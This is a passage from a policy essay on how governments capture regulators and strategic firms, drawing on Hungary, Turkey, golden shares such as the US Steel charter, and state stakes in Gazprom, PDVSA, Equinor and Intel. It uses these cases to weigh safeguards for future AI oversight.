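Each decision in the last step can look lawful, so the abuse shows up only in the pattern of decisions. For example, a regulator might block a merger, or an auditor might find an error in a rival's accounts, and the finding may be correct.

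The break-even test includes only the danger that a check adds, so it matters which powers a leader inherited and which he created. Hungary and Turkey had both kinds.

### Hungary after 2010

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won about 53% of the vote in April 2010, and the electoral system turned that into two-thirds of the seats. This was enough to amend the constitution and to pass "cardinal laws", which need a two-thirds majority. Verfassungsblog notes that the two-thirds requirements no longer forced anyone to compromise. Fidesz used cardinal laws to entrench its policies, expecting that a later government with a simple majority could not change them.

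Hungary's government started with the media regulator. Parliament created a new Media Council in 2010 and gave its five members, all Fidesz nominees, nine-year terms. The council also gained a say over media mergers. *The Restructuring of the Hungarian Media System* (Urbán, 2024) describes how it used this in 2011 to stop two foreign publishers, Axel Springer and Ringier, from combining their Hungarian businesses. To merge, they had to sell many of their titles, which an Austrian investor bought in 2014. In October 2016 he closed the leading left-wing daily, *Népszabadság*, overnight. Weeks later, he sold the publishing company to a firm linked to a friend of the prime minister.

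The 2011 veto may have been justified, since both publishers had large market shares. But in 2018, owners close to Fidesz gave their companies, with 476 media brands, to a single foundation, KESMA. The government declared the deal of national strategic importance, which exempted it from review by the Media Council and the competition authority.

Hungarian ministries, councils and state companies buy advertising space, and *State advertising as an instrument of transformation of the media market* (Bátorfy and Urbán, 2019) finds that governments already used this spending to favour friendly newspapers before 2010. The state's share of newspapers' advertising revenue rose from 6.6% in 2006 to 26% by 2017. After 2010, the state's share fell below 10% at *Népszabadság* and rose above 50% at the conservative *Magyar Nemzet*. When the owner of *Magyar Nemzet* fell out with Orbán in 2015, the government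 stopped advertising in his media. It then supplied almost all the advertising revenue of a new loyal daily, which Bátorfy and Urbán estimate sold fewer than 10,000 copies.

In 2014 the Hungarian government centralized state advertising by requiring all public bodies to buy it through a new office. The media researcher Gábor Polyák, interviewed in Cacciati (2026), *After Orbán, can Hungary reclaim its media?*, says that the income from state advertising let loyal outlets offer private companies very cheap advertising, which deprived independent competitors of revenue.

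Special taxes on particular industries also predate Orbán. *Sectoral Special Taxes in Hungary as Instruments of a Populist Fiscal Policy* (Varju and Papp, 2022) traces them to a 2006 tax on banks' interest income and a 2008 tax on energy companies. Orbán's government added turnover taxes whose rates rise steeply with a company's size, so they can single out one firm without naming it. Its 2014 advertising tax exempted the first half billion forints of a company's advertising turnover and took 40%, later 50%, of anything above 20 billion.

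Only one media company, the German-owned broadcaster RTL, was large enough to pay the top rate of Hungary's advertising tax. Portfolio's *Hungary's advertising tax seen designed specifically for RTL* (2014) cites an unnamed government source who said this was deliberate, because RTL's main channel refused to take a pro-Fidesz line. XpatLoop's *RTL Pays Over 1 Billion Hungarian Forints In Ad Tax* (2014) put RTL's payments at 1.05 billion of the roughly 1.3 billion forints the tax had raised.

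The foundations that received public assets were almost entirely Orbán's creation. Átlátszó (2022), a Hungarian investigative outlet, reports that the government transferred universities and companies to foundations run largely by pro-Fidesz figures, who could stay in their posts indefinitely without government supervision. Two of the foundations each received 10% of the oil company MOL and 10% of the drug maker Richter. According to XpatLoop's *Foundations Set Up By Gov't Get Multi Billion Forint Dividends* (2023), each was due 36 billion forints in dividends that year. The prime minister's political director chaired one. MOL's chief executive led the other, so he helped control a tenth of MOL's shares.

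### Turkey after 2016

Turkey fits the inheritance argument better. Its Savings Deposit Insurance Fund, which dates from 1983, repays depositors when a bank fails. During the banking crisis around 2000 it took over about twenty banks, and lawmakers let it pursue the owners' other assets to recover the money. This was sensible because some owners had looted their own banks.

The fund soon affected politics too. In 2004 it seized more than 200 companies from the Uzan family, whose bank had collapsed in an enormous fraud. A member of the family, Cem Uzan, led a party that competed with Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's. In 2007 the fund seized the newspaper *Sabah* and the television channel ATV from another businessman. It sold them for $1.1 billion to a group whose chief executive was Erdoğan's son-in-law, and two state banks lent the group most of the money.

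Criminal law gave the government another means of control over companies. A code that parliament passed in 2004, during reforms meant to help Turkey join the European Union, lets a judge appoint trustees to run a company if there is strong suspicion that people are using it for certain serious crimes. In October 2015, six days before a general election, a judge appointed trustees to run Koza İpek, a mining and media group. Its owner was close to the preacher Fethullah Gülen, a former ally of Erdoğan who had become his enemy. Two days after the appointment, police entered the group's television studios and the trustees took control of its channels.

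In July 2016 part of the army attempted a coup, in which about 250 people died. The government blamed Gülen's movement and declared a state of emergency. About six weeks later, an emergency decree transferred the trustees' powers to the deposit insurance fund and allowed it to sell the companies. By mid-2017 the fund was running about 965 companies, with some 46,000 employees and assets of around 41 billion lira, then roughly $11 billion. The government said these businesses had financed people who tried to overthrow it. That may have been true of some, but many owners lost control before any court convicted them.

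| Lever | Already in place | Added as democracy weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary: media regulator | Board with members from several parties | Media Council of Fidesz nominees, with a say over mergers (2010) |
| Hungary: state advertising | Public bodies favoured friendly media | Central buying office (2014) |
| Hungary: sector taxes | Bank and energy taxes (2006, 2008) | Steep taxes on turnover (2010, 2014) |
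| Hungary: foundations | Ordinary foundations | New type that received public assets (2019–21) |
| Turkey: deposit insurance fund | Control of failed banks and their owners' assets | Power to run and sell companies under criminal investigation (2016) |
| Turkey: trustees | Judge could appoint them (2004) | New single-judge courts (2014); transfer of trustees' powers to the fund (2016) |

Erdoğan's own party, which many liberals then supported, had a majority when parliament passed the 2004 code, so he didn't inherit all of this from another leader. The argument requires only that a government its supporters trusted becomes one they should fear, even if its leader stays the same.

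Hungary supports the argument less than its reputation suggests, because Orbán could write new laws whenever the old ones were inadequate. Polyák contrasts him with populists in the United States and Poland, who never had such unlimited power. Winter and Bullock (2026) note in *Radical Optionality* that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. A US president has to rely much more on existing statutes, as the Commerce Department did with export controls in June. Inherited legal powers are therefore probably a bigger danger in the United States than they were in Hungary.

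### The case for building capacity early

Winter and Bullock nevertheless want governments to spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate AI, while avoiding heavy regulation for now. They think AI could transform society within ten years, which would make some government oversight inevitable. It takes years to hire experts, set up secure testing and draft flexible laws, so a government that waits for proof of danger will have to improvise, perhaps by rushing into a single national AI project.

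Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments could lose all ability to restrain AI. AI chips could spread until nobody can track them. On the estimates he cites, better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, so dangerous training could eventually move to small, unmonitored sites. Once a firm has trained a dangerous model, nobody knows how to verify that it has deleted every copy. Barnett thinks it may be impossible to recognise these points of no return in advance. He therefore wants governments to track chips now, keep chip production concentrated and require new chips to prove their location in order to work.

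Critics of such plans ask who will hold this capacity in ten years, and Winter shares some of their concern. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) expect AI to strengthen the president against Congress and the courts unless policy prevents it, partly because AI systems, unlike civil servants, would not by default leak abuses to the press. Because of this danger, Winter and Bullock deliberately left broader emergency powers out of their proposals. They recommend reporting rules, audits, whistleblower protection, model testing and better hiring, which they say don't lend themselves to abuse.

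When democracy erodes, governments can use audits against their opponents. A few months before Hungary's 2018 election, the State Audit Office, which dates from 1989 and was then led by a former Fidesz legislator, penalised the opposition party Jobbik by more than 600 million forints over cheap billboards. The party had no proper appeal to a court. In Turkey, tax inspectors billed the country's largest media group, Doğan, about $2.5 billion in 2009 after its newspapers had angered Erdoğan. The group later sold its newspapers and television channels to owners friendlier to the government.

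In both cases the inspectors' findings led directly to a crippling penalty. An AI testing office that can only report its findings to Congress and the public would be much less useful to an autocrat. Most of what Winter and Bullock propose could take this form. But they also rely on the White House, along with Congress, to restrain overzealous regulators, and the White House is no help if the president is the one misusing those regulators.

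Barnett's account has a larger gap. It lists fifteen ways to lose the option of restraint, including lobbying by AI companies, but doesn't discuss how a government might misuse the systems he wants it to build. If officials controlled the system that confirms a chip's location, they could perhaps switch off a disfavoured firm's data centre. A system that only reported locations would be safer, though easier to evade.

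Still, he has a strong reply. Voters can remove a bad government, as Hungarians did in April 2026 after 16 years of Orbán, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have copied it. The reply is weaker if advanced AI lets a bad government stay in office permanently.

Both sides could accept letting the government build expertise now without giving it powers to command firms. A determined leader could still take those powers in a crisis, as Turkey's emergency decree shows. But he would have to do so openly, and he might fail in a country with working courts and an independent legislature.

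### Which limits would have held?

Narrow grounds for intervention constrained the Media Council less than one might hope. Its task was to protect "media diversity", but Urbán points out that in 14 years it never developed a way to measure this. It could therefore block two mergers between independent companies and approve those of government allies. A numerical limit on market share might have led to the same veto in 2011, but it would have made the later approvals harder to justify, though the government would presumably have exempted KESMA from the limit anyway.

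Precise rules can also be unfair. Hungary's advertising tax had exact rates, but it was a weapon against the one company in its top band. In February 2015, Turkey's banking regulator gave the deposit insurance fund control of Bank Asya, which was close to Gülen, because many shareholders had not supplied required documents. That ground was narrow and checkable, but regulators can still enforce such rules selectively. This supports writing specific triggers, such as disabled logs, into an AI law, and also requiring regulators to check every large developer for them equally often.

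How much court approval protected a firm depended on which judges gave it. Turkish law required that trustees be appointed by a judge, and a judge did appoint them. But since 2014 these decisions had belonged to new single-judge courts, and a firm could normally challenge a ruling only before another judge of the same kind. The day after the 2016 coup attempt, the authorities suspended more than 2,700 judges and prosecutors. The Constitutional Court later decided that it could not review emergency decrees.

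Hungary's courts remained a check on the government somewhat longer. They ruled several times against the Media Council in its dispute with the opposition station Klubrádió, which kept its frequency until 2021. The most effective pressure against the advertising tax came from the European Commission, which ordered Hungary to suspend it in March 2015, according to *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2674* (2024). Within three months, parliament had replaced the steep bands with a single rate of 5.3% above a small allowance. The Commission eventually lost in the EU's courts, which found that it had not proved the tax was unlawful state aid, but by then Hungary had abolished the original tax and arranged refunds. RTL survived, and Cacciati counts it among the few independent outlets that still had a large audience in 2026. An American AI firm would have no comparable outside body to turn to.

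**Sunset clauses**, which end a power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, failed in Hungary. The country's 2010 taxes on retail, telecoms and energy were supposed to last three years, but Bryant (2010) reported in the *Financial Times* that the government was already planning that November to keep them longer. Varju and Papp find that the taxes did lapse on schedule, but by then parliament had passed a separate tax on phone calls and messages. The retail tax returned in April 2020 with the same bands, through an emergency decree to pay for the pandemic. A statute soon replaced the decree, and its stated aims don't mention the pandemic.

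Turkey's state of emergency also had an expiry date, which parliament postponed seven times. When it ended in July 2018, parliament put several emergency powers into ordinary law for three more years and later extended some of them. In autumn 2025, the deposit insurance fund was still taking over companies, including the opposition television channel Tele1.

An expiry date on a government check only helps if the leader might lose the vote to renew it. The leader controlled parliament in both countries, but a president facing a divided Congress often would not have that control. A divided Congress could let a useful check lapse, though, and a founder with bad intentions could wait for it to expire. Renewing inspection powers automatically, and requiring a fresh vote only for the power to block models, would reduce this problem.

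Requiring officials to publish their reasons would have been the easiest reform, and probably the weakest alone. The Media Council would have found it harder to treat similar mergers differently if it had published a method and applied it each time. In Turkey, a decree of July 2016 closed 131 media outlets by name without giving reasons for any particular one. Reasons would have given the owners something to contest, but few judges were then willing to hear their cases. Published reasons are most useful early, while newspapers can still print them and voters can still react.

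**Shared custody** means that a power can be used only if separate bodies agree. *The rise and fall of constitutionalism in Hungary* (2018) describes an ambitious version, a 1994 rule that required four-fifths of parliament to agree before anyone prepared a new constitution. But an ordinary two-thirds amendment could remove the rule itself. Fidesz removed it that way in 2010 and then wrote a new constitution alone.

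Hungary's parties had also shared control of the broadcasting regulator before 2010. According to Bátorfy and Urbán, Fidesz and the governing Socialists used this control to jointly subvert the award of two national radio frequencies, one of which went to a station close to Fidesz. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* suggests a board with several kinds of members, along with outside audits and sunset clauses, for any state-led AI project. Judging by the Hungarian case, such a board needs members who gain nothing by dividing the benefits among themselves.

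A board can also be too independent. The Hungarian National Assembly's *Act IX of 2021 on public interest asset management foundations* (2021) praises the foundations' independence from the government, but this independence protected loyalists from whoever won the next election. An AI licensing board with long, secure terms could likewise stay under a former president's control for years. It would help to stagger the terms and have Congress and the president each choose some members, so that no single election could fill the board. Turkey had kept its bank regulator, deposit insurance fund and criminal courts formally separate, but by 2016 the same government had power over all of them.

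## What does a golden share let a government do?

A golden share is a share or contract right that gives a state special vetoes over a company's decisions, whatever its economic stake. It gives the government a position inside the company, whereas leaders in Hungary and Turkey put pressure on companies mostly from outside, through regulators, taxes and courts. For frontier AI it looks like an attractive compromise, because officials could stop a few disastrous decisions and leave managers to run everything else. How well that works depends heavily on what the vetoes cover.

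### How the device works

The company usually creates a special class of one share and issues it to a minister. The company's articles of association (its basic rules, called a charter in the United States) list decisions that are invalid without the holder's consent. The list typically covers takeovers, sales of important assets, moving the headquarters abroad and changes to the list. A government can put similar rights in a contract instead, but it would then normally have to sue if the company broke it.

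Ordinary shares give influence in proportion to their number, along with a claim on profits. In July 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) described Sam Altman's idea that leading AI companies should give the government 5% of their equity. Holders of the other 95% could easily outvote the government. A golden share may pay no dividend and carry no ordinary vote, but on the listed matters its holder can defeat all other shareholders combined.

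### Britain's privatisations

Margaret Thatcher's governments made golden shares popular in the 1980s, when they sold state companies such as Britoil, Jaguar, Rolls-Royce and the airport operator BAA. Ministers wanted private owners but feared that foreigners would quickly buy the companies. A common clause stopped any single investor from holding more than 15% of a company.

The protection lasted only as long as the minister chose to keep it. Jaguar's golden share was due to last until the end of 1990, but in October 1989 the government announced that it would give up the share early. Jaguar's managers, who had been negotiating a smaller deal with General Motors, suddenly lost their protection from a takeover, and within days Ford agreed to buy the company.

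When BP bid for Britoil, the Treasury could have used its golden share to outvote BP and keep control of the board. In 1988 it agreed not to, after BP gave assurances about Britoil's operations in Scotland. The share didn't let the government order investment in Scotland, but BP wanted undisturbed control, so the government could ask for something in return for not using its votes.

### The European court's test

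The EU Court of Justice began striking down golden shares in the early 2000s because they discouraged investors from other member states. France lost a case in 2002 over its golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine. Investors needed a minister's approval to pass certain ownership thresholds, and they could not tell from the rules when he would refuse. The Court accepted that France could protect its oil supply in a crisis, but not with such open-ended discretion.

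Belgium won its case on the same day. Its golden shares in a pipeline company and a gas company let a minister oppose the sale of strategic assets and certain management decisions that endangered national energy policy. The companies did not need prior approval. The minister had to object within strict time limits and give formal reasons, and a court could review the objection.

Together, these rulings set a fairly demanding test. A special veto must:

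- protect a genuine public interest, such as public security, and not a purely economic one
- apply without discrimination by nationality
- go no further than necessary
- rest on precise, objective criteria that investors can know in advance
- leave the company an effective appeal to a court

Britain lost the BAA case in 2003. The government's share let it block the sale of major airports, and the articles capped any investor's votes at 15%. Britain argued that these were ordinary company rules that investors had accepted when they bought shares, and did not try to defend them on public interest grounds. The Court disagreed, because the state had used its public authority to put the rules in the articles. A Spanish-led group bought BAA in 2006.

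The government powers challenged in the 2007 Volkswagen case came from a 1960 German law rather than a golden share. The law capped every shareholder's votes at 20% and required majorities of more than 80% for important decisions, so the state of Lower Saxony could block them with about a fifth of the votes. It also reserved board seats for the federal and state governments. Germany said the law protected workers, but could not explain why that required public authorities to have such a strong and permanent position. Germany later removed the voting cap and the reserved seats but kept the 80% rule, which survived a second challenge in 2013 and still lets Lower Saxony block major decisions.

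The Court was protecting cross-border investment rather than democracy, and it mostly judged rules as written. But its test also suits the problem of official capture, because a dishonest minister would want vague criteria and weak rights of appeal.

### Embraer and Boeing

Brazil kept a golden share when it privatised the aircraft maker Embraer in 1994. The share lets the government veto a change of control and several decisions about military programmes, including who is trained in the technology. When Boeing began talks about a deal with Embraer in 2017, President Michel Temer ruled out selling control of the company. The companies eventually agreed that Boeing would buy 80% of the commercial aircraft business, while Embraer kept its defence business and a majority stake in a separate venture for its military transport plane.

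President Jair Bolsonaro's government approved the deal in January 2019 without using the veto. The veto power had very likely influenced the deal anyway, in keeping with its purpose of protecting Brazil's military supplier. Boeing abandoned the purchase in April 2020. Brazil's golden share allowed it to block the sale but not to make Boeing complete it.

### China's 1% shares

Chinese "special management shares" are stakes, usually about 1%, that state-backed funds hold in the domestic subsidiaries of internet companies. In 2020 a state-backed investor bought 1% of a Weibo subsidiary that holds licences for the social media platform, and gained the right to appoint one of three directors and a veto over certain content decisions and future financing. In 2021 a similar investor took 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary in China and one of its three board seats. According to Techdirt's *Corporate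 Deal Making Made Easy* (2025), TikTok has suggested that this arrangement applies only to ByteDance's Chinese business.

The state's vetoes at Weibo are much more intrusive than Brazil's at Embraer, even though both allow the state only to refuse. Embraer seldom changes owners, but a social media company decides all day what to publish. A director who can veto each of those decisions is in effect an editor, because managers will soon stop proposing things he dislikes.

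However, the shares add less than they might seem to, because Chinese regulators can already order platforms to delete material and can withdraw their licences. The board seat probably matters most because it lets the state hear about plans earlier and object more quietly. In a country with independent courts and a free press, the same 1% share would increase the government's power much more.

### The US Steel charter

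The US government obtained its golden share in US Steel through foreign-investment law, which lets the president block foreign purchases of American companies on national security grounds. President Biden used this power in January 2025 to stop Japan's Nippon Steel from buying US Steel. His order reserved the president's right to issue further orders, as the law firm Weil explains, and President Trump used that right to reopen the case. In June, he approved the $14 billion purchase on condition that the government received a golden share, which gave it lasting rights over how the company would operate.

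Nippon Steel's *Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation* (2025) reports that the golden share carries no dividend or ordinary vote and that the government cannot transfer it. Techdirt reproduces the relevant part of the June 2025 charter, which has ten clauses.

| Clause | US Steel needs consent to | Limits and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| a | Change its charter | Changes that the security agreement provides for |
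| b | Change its name, leave Pittsburgh or reincorporate abroad | None |
| c | Cut, waive or delay promised investment | Depends on receiving permits quickly |
| d | Close, idle or sell a plant | Granite City until June 2027, others until June 2035; temporary idling and events beyond its control exempt |
| e | Disregard official recommendations on trade actions | None |
| f | Make a material purchase of a US business that competes with it or its suppliers | None |
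| g | Charge, on average over six months, less than 85% of a US steel price index | None |
| h | Take direct financial aid from Japan's government | Commercial loans from state lenders and research aid in Japan exempt |
| i | Cut employees' base salaries | Until June 2030 |
| j | Materially change where it gets raw materials and steel in the US | Changes meant to benefit the company or its customers exempt |

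Clauses (b), (f) and (h) resemble a traditional golden share. Clause (j) is probably weaker than it looks, since managers could say that almost any change was meant to benefit the company. Clause (c) is much stronger, because Nippon Steel promised to invest about $11 billion by 2028, and a power to refuse any reduction is close to a power to make it spend the money.

Clause (e) is worded as a veto but gives officials the power to command. If the Treasury and Commerce departments recommend a "trade action", presumably a step such as asking the government for duties on imported steel, the company needs consent *not* to follow the recommendation, so officials can force it to act by withholding consent.

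The charter names Donald Trump and requires consent from him or someone he designates while he is president. At any other time, consent must come from Treasury and Commerce. The White House told Spotlight PA (2025) that the share belonged to "whoever the president is", but that is not what the consent clause provides. A later president could presumably instruct the two departments, but both would have to consent in writing, which would at least involve more people and leave more records.

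The government can also appoint one director, whom Nippon Steel describes as independent. In his *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) wrote that he held the share and had an "exclusive right" to choose the director. He appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer who may well be independent of Nippon Steel but is hardly independent of the president. Trump also designated another Commerce official, William Kimmitt, to exercise the consent powers.

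This share would probably fail the European test. The ten clauses do not specify the grounds on which officials may refuse or how long they may take. The wider security agreement might do so, but it is confidential. Prices and salaries are also hard to defend as national security concerns, and the Council on Foreign Relations considers it unprecedented for such a review to impose measures unrelated to security. Hunton's *Nippon Steel Completes Acquisition of US Steel Under National Security Agreement* adds that the administration's own policy, announced that February, had called for an end to open-ended agreements.

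### When does blocking become directing?

In September 2025, US Steel told 800 workers at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, that it would stop operations there in November but keep paying them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary who later sent the letter about Fable, called the company's chief executive. Paoli (2025), in *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel*, reports that Lutnick said he would not allow the closure and that Trump would use the golden share. The company reversed its decision within days.

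The veto as written allowed this, and many people in Granite City were surely glad of it. But blocking a plant closure forces the company to keep running the plant. Whether a veto works as an order depends on what the company has to do after the official refuses. If Brazil refuses a takeover of Embraer, the company carries on as before, but if Washington refuses a closure, US Steel has to keep buying steel slabs, paying for power and selling the output, perhaps at a loss.

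In December 2025 U.S. Steel decided to restart a blast furnace at Granite City that it had idled two years earlier. The Congressional Research Service's *Nippon Steel's Acquisition of U.S. Steel* (2026) notes that Nippon Steel had not publicly considered this investment at the time of the purchase. None of the ten clauses lets officials order a restart. The company may have had good commercial reasons for it, and nothing public shows that officials demanded it. But because officials exercise the veto by telephone, outsiders cannot tell whether the company acted for commercial reasons or under pressure, which is a problem with this kind of veto.

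Officials can also use a veto to give orders, by trading their consent for something else, as they did with Anthropic in June 2026. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a permission is worth $100 million to a firm, and an official will grant it only if the firm drops a lawsuit against his ministry. If the firm can't appeal, it should accept any demand that costs it less than $100 million. If it can go to court with a 90% chance of winning, but the delay would cost it $40 million, going to court is worth $54 million on average (90% of the remaining $60 million). The official can still extract concessions that cost the firm up to $46 million.

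If the firm were certain to win, that figure would fall only to $40 million. If the cost of delay were cut to $5 million and the odds stayed at 90%, it would fall to $14.5 million. A quick court therefore protects the firm much better than a slow one that always gets the answer right. The firm is also safer if it seldom needs permission, or if officials have to give reasons that would expose an unrelated demand.

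Some lawyers see this bargaining as an advantage. The Harvard Law Review comment *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* defends the share as legally sound and more flexible than the usual agreements, which impose fixed restrictions. A golden share creates an "ongoing dialogue" in which the company can persuade the government not to use its veto, which helps when circumstances change. But an official could also use a private dialogue to ask for favours, and the comment acknowledges that courts cannot review the president's finding that a purchase threatens national security.

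The comment also points out that companies agree to these terms. Harrell (2025), however, thinks in *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* that some may be agreeing under duress, and notes that a company that has formally consented is unlikely to sue. The courts might therefore never rule on the worst bargains.

The veto also affects the company's negotiations with others. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) reports that the steelworkers' union entered wage negotiations with some job protections already in place. One labour law professor said this could be significant leverage under a consistently pro-union president but was otherwise "a wild card". A president could offer to waive a clause if the company settled, or to enforce it if the union endorsed him. Nobody has reported either kind of offer, but the charter would not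 prevent one.

### A narrow golden share in an AI firm

A golden share in a frontier AI firm could be limited to two decisions, moving model weights abroad and changing control of the firm. It would be far narrower than the US Steel share, and a European judge would probably accept its basic purpose because a foreign government that obtained the weights could use the model for cyberattacks, which is a matter of public security. Keeping jobs or tax revenue at home would not be a good enough reason.

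The clause on weights is riskier than it sounds. A large AI firm may need to run its models in data centres in several countries, and it would then need official consent for every new version, perhaps many times a year. Because a delay of a few weeks could lose the firm customers to a rival, an official could demand nearly anything in return for consent, much as a state-appointed director at a Chinese firm can by using power over content.

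Following the Belgian model would remove most of this leverage. The government would publish a security standard for foreign data centres, and the firm would only have to notify officials before sending weights to a centre that met it. Officials would have perhaps 20 days to object, with written evidence that the site failed the standard, and silence would count as consent. A judge with access to secret evidence would need to hear any appeal within days.

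A change of control happens much less often, but the term needs a numerical definition, such as one investor gaining more than half the votes. If it could include any large investment, officials would have power over the firm's funding, and frontier AI firms need a lot of it. The clause may also be unnecessary, because the United States can already block foreign buyers. The share would mainly add a veto over domestic buyers, where the security argument is weaker and a president would be more tempted to steer the firm towards a friend.

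Whatever its terms, a golden share that a president obtained through the existing foreign-investment process would have trouble meeting the Court's last criterion, because American judges cannot review the underlying security finding. To meet it, Congress would have to create the share by statute and provide a proper appeal.

Even a well-designed golden share would prevent only a small part of insider capture. It could stop a founder from moving his best model beyond the reach of inspectors or selling the firm to an ally. But he could still secretly train the model to be loyal to him, or keep exclusive access to it, without leaving the country. The control clause might even protect him, since investors who wanted to remove him by selling the firm would need the government's consent, and a friendly minister could refuse. So *e* in the break-even test would be low, and the share would be worth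 having only if *c* were even lower.

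## How do leaders take over strategic firms through state stakes and board seats?

A golden share mostly lets a government block a company's decisions, but a large holding of ordinary shares can let it choose who runs the company, which is more useful to a leader who wants the company to take a particular action.

A leader usually takes over a firm by using the state's shares to elect directors, who then replace the chief executive. The new chief executive redirects the company's money, information or services to serve the leader's ends. Electing directors and replacing a chief executive are ordinary steps under company law, and even the redirection can look like a business decision. The state doesn't always need a majority of the shares, because small shareholders often don't vote.

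### Gazprom and NTV

In 2000 the Russian state owned about 38% of Gazprom, which produced most of the country's gas. This stake had given the state little control for much of the 1990s, because the government had let Gazprom's chief executive, Rem Vyakhirev, vote most of the state's shares.

Vladimir Putin, who became president in 2000, used the shares to change the company's leadership without needing a new law. After the annual meeting that June, government representatives held five of the eleven board seats, and Putin's aide Dmitry Medvedev became chairman. On 30 May 2001, as Vyakhirev's contract was running out, the board replaced him with Alexei Miller, a deputy energy minister who had worked with Putin in St Petersburg.

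By then Gazprom had already taken over NTV, a private national television channel that had strongly criticized the war in Chechnya. NTV's owner, Vladimir Gusinsky, had borrowed heavily, and Gazprom had guaranteed two of his loans, totaling about $470 million. When Gazprom had to repay the first in March 2000, it became his creditor. In June the authorities jailed Gusinsky for three days on fraud charges. In July he agreed to sell his media business to Gazprom, and the press minister signed an annex promising to end the prosecution. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2004 that Russia had wrongly used his detention as a bargaining tool.

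Gusinsky repudiated that deal once he was abroad, but a later settlement left Gazprom with 46% of NTV. On 3 April 2001, Gazprom replaced the channel's board, with a small American shareholder providing the rest of the shares needed. Eleven days later the new managers took over the studios, and many of the journalists left.

The order of events doesn't quite fit the four steps, since Vyakhirev was still in charge when Gazprom took NTV. But his contract was up for renewal and Gazprom's chairman came from the Kremlin, so the threat of dismissal was probably enough to make him cooperate. Gazprom could also describe the takeover as debt collection, and Gusinsky did owe the money.

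Gazprom shows the risk of capture by both insiders and officials. Under Vyakhirev, valuable assets went to companies connected with managers and their families, and many investors welcomed his removal. Miller recovered some of those assets. The state's board seats let it act against the insiders, but they also gave the president power over a national television channel.

### The fight over PDVSA

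Venezuela's government owned all of the oil company PDVSA, and the country's president appointed its board, so Hugo Chávez did not have to acquire a stake or board seats first. In February 2002 he made Gastón Parra, a left-wing academic, the company's president and appointed several directors whom managers considered unqualified. The managers protested that promotion at PDVSA had always depended on merit. On 7 April, Chávez blew a whistle as he dismissed seven of them by name on live television.

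The protests grew into a general strike and then a coup, which removed Chávez for two days. While he was gone, a PDVSA manager announced that Cuba would not get another barrel of oil. After his return, Chávez reinstated the dismissed managers and replaced Parra with someone more conciliatory.

The truce lasted until December, when much of the company's staff joined a strike meant to force Chávez out. Oil output fell from about three million barrels a day to a small fraction of that. The strike collapsed in early February 2003, and the government dismissed about 18,000 people, almost half the workforce.

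It is hard to say who was capturing the company at this point. Chávez was an elected president using a lawful power of appointment, and the managers were shutting down the economy to get rid of him. His later use of PDVSA is easier to judge. The company spent billions of dollars a year on his social programmes, largely outside the ordinary budget. A few weeks before the 2006 presidential election, a video showed Rafael Ramírez, the energy minister and president of PDVSA, telling managers that the company was "red", the colour of Chávez's movement. He said that anyone who disagreed should leave.

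The strike also shows how much staff can resist even when the leader holds every vote. Chávez lost two months of oil income and much expertise that the company never fully replaced. A leader who took over an AI firm whose models did most of the engineering would lose much less from a strike.

### Why has Norway's larger stake been safer?

Norway owns 67% of the oil company Equinor, far more than Russia owned of Gazprom in 2001, so the size of the stake can't explain the difference. Norway's government has also used its power over the board. In 1987 the oil minister replaced the board of Statoil, as Equinor was then called, because of huge cost overruns at a refinery, and the chief executive soon left too. But there is no known case of a Norwegian government using the company against political opponents or the press.

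Some of the protection comes from how the company is governed. Ministers and members of parliament do not sit on the board. Shareholders elect two-thirds of a body called the corporate assembly, and employees elect the rest. The assembly chooses the directors, who choose the chief executive. This slows a minister down, but a determined one could still use the state's votes to fill most of the assembly with loyalists. Gazprom also had private shareholders and directors from outside the government, but they did not prevent its takeover of the television channel NTV.

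How the state handles the oil money probably matters more. In 1985, politicians who feared that Statoil (now Equinor) was becoming too powerful moved much of its oilfield income into direct state ownership. Most of the state's oil revenue now goes into a separate wealth fund, and parliament decides how much the government may spend. A leader who captured Equinor would therefore not control most of the country's oil money.

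The institutions outside the company probably matter most. Norwegian governments often lack a majority in parliament, and parliament can dismiss them by a simple vote. A minister who installed a crony at Equinor would also face the auditor general, independent courts and newspapers that the company doesn't own. Norway had most of these institutions before it found oil. Three companies are too few to separate the effects, but it would be unwise to copy Equinor's share structure and expect the same results.

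### The US government's stake in Intel

The US government has become a much more active investor since 2025. In *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a podcast from this summer, Patterson and Mallaby count 30 announced deals worth $26.7 billion across several departments. Harrell notes that earlier American stakes, such as those in banks and General Motors after 2008, generally came with a plan to sell once the crisis had passed. Most of the new ones have no such plan.

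The US government's largest such stake is about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government exchanged grants already promised to the company for up to 433 million shares. Bloomberg Government's *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (2026) reports that President Trump had called for the removal of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, shortly before the deal, and that Tan won him over and kept his job. Trump therefore already had leverage over Tan without the shares.

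On paper the stake is passive. It brings no board seat and no special right to information, GovCon Wire reports. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) sets out the voting terms. The Commerce Department must vote for the board's nominees and follow its recommendations, except in votes on actions that would:

- breach the agreement
- seriously hamper Intel's ability to carry it out
- end or seriously harm the company's relationship with the US government

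These terms give officials far less power than Putin had at Gazprom, but they strengthen company insiders, because the existing directors start every contested vote with about a tenth of the shares on their side. Intel warned its investors that the arrangement would reduce the influence of other stockholders. The exception for harm to the government relationship is also rather wide. For example, if investors proposed that Intel cancel a government contract, Commerce could vote as it liked.

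The agreement does handle resale well. The government could not sell its shares for the first year, which ended around August 2026, and can now sell them only through offerings to a broad group of investors. It therefore can't pass the whole stake to a friend of the president.

The government has also acted on Intel's behalf in ways that don't require shareholder votes. Mallaby cites a newspaper account of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick calling other technology leaders and urging them to consider Intel when they needed chips. If the account is accurate, the government isn't a very passive shareholder, because it promoted Intel to potential customers that it also regulates.

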